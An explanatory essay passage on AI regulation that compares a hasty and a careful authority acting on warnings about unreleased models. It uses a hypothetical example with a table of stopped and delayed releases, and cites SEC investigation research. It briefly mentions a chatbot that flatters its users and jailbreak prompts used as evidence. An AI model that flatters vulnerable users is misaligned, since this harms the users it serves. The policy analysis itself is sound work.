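Even a slow investigation can hurt a company that regulators never charge. Solomon and Soltes (2021), in *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*, studied the financial fraud investigations that the SEC began between 2002 and 2005. Companies that disclosed an investigation had significantly negative share returns that year even if no charges followed, according to Benefits Canada. Companies chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have had other troubles. An order to withdraw a model would be far more damaging than a disclosure because it would stop sales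 as well as worry investors.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an authority receives 100 plausible warnings, 40 of them false, each about an unreleased model with a 56-day window. A hasty authority issues an order in 14 days without checking the facts. A careful one takes 28 days and rejects 36 of the 40 false warnings. The formula gives the hasty authority a 75% chance of acting before each release and the careful one 50%.

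| Result per 100 warnings | 40 false | 80 false |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases stopped by the hasty authority | 45 | 15 |
| Dangerous releases stopped by the careful authority | 30 | 10 |
| Sound releases held up by the hasty authority | 30 | 60 |
| Sound releases held up by the careful authority | 2 | 4 |

With 40 false warnings, the hasty authority stops 15 more dangerous releases and holds up 28 more sound ones. If each needless order lasts 18 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, developers lose 504 days of sales in total, or nine release intervals. Acting hastily is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does, on average, about twice as much harm as a needless 18-day delay. With 80 false warnings, close to the share of matters the SEC closes, a dangerous release has to do about 11 times as much harm.

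A model that helped someone start an epidemic would easily pass either test. But most dangerous releases may lead to no serious harm. If only one in 100 did, that one would have to do about 190 times as much harm as a needless delay in the first case, and about 1,100 times as much in the second. Acting quickly may still be justified for a warning about biological weapons, but probably not for a warning that a chatbot flatters its users, even though flattery can be a serious danger to a vulnerable user.

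The share of false warnings may also depend on how carefully the authority checks them. If officials were known to issue orders without checking, a rival could gain by sending them a false report, because an 18-day order would take up more than a third of the median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Evidence that officials can reproduce, such as a set of jailbreak prompts, reduces the error without taking more time. If an insider has no such evidence, an authority can still send questions early and wait to issue orders, because a needless order can stop a launch, whereas answering a needless question only takes some staff time. Suppose the authority in the example with 40 false warnings sent questions on day 14 in all 100 cases and issued orders on day 28 only where its checks supported the warning. It would hold up only two sound releases. Its questions would reach the developer before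 45 of the 60 dangerous releases, and its orders would arrive in time for 30 of them. In the 15 cases where only the questions arrived in time, the developer would have to decide whether to launch while an official was waiting for its answer.
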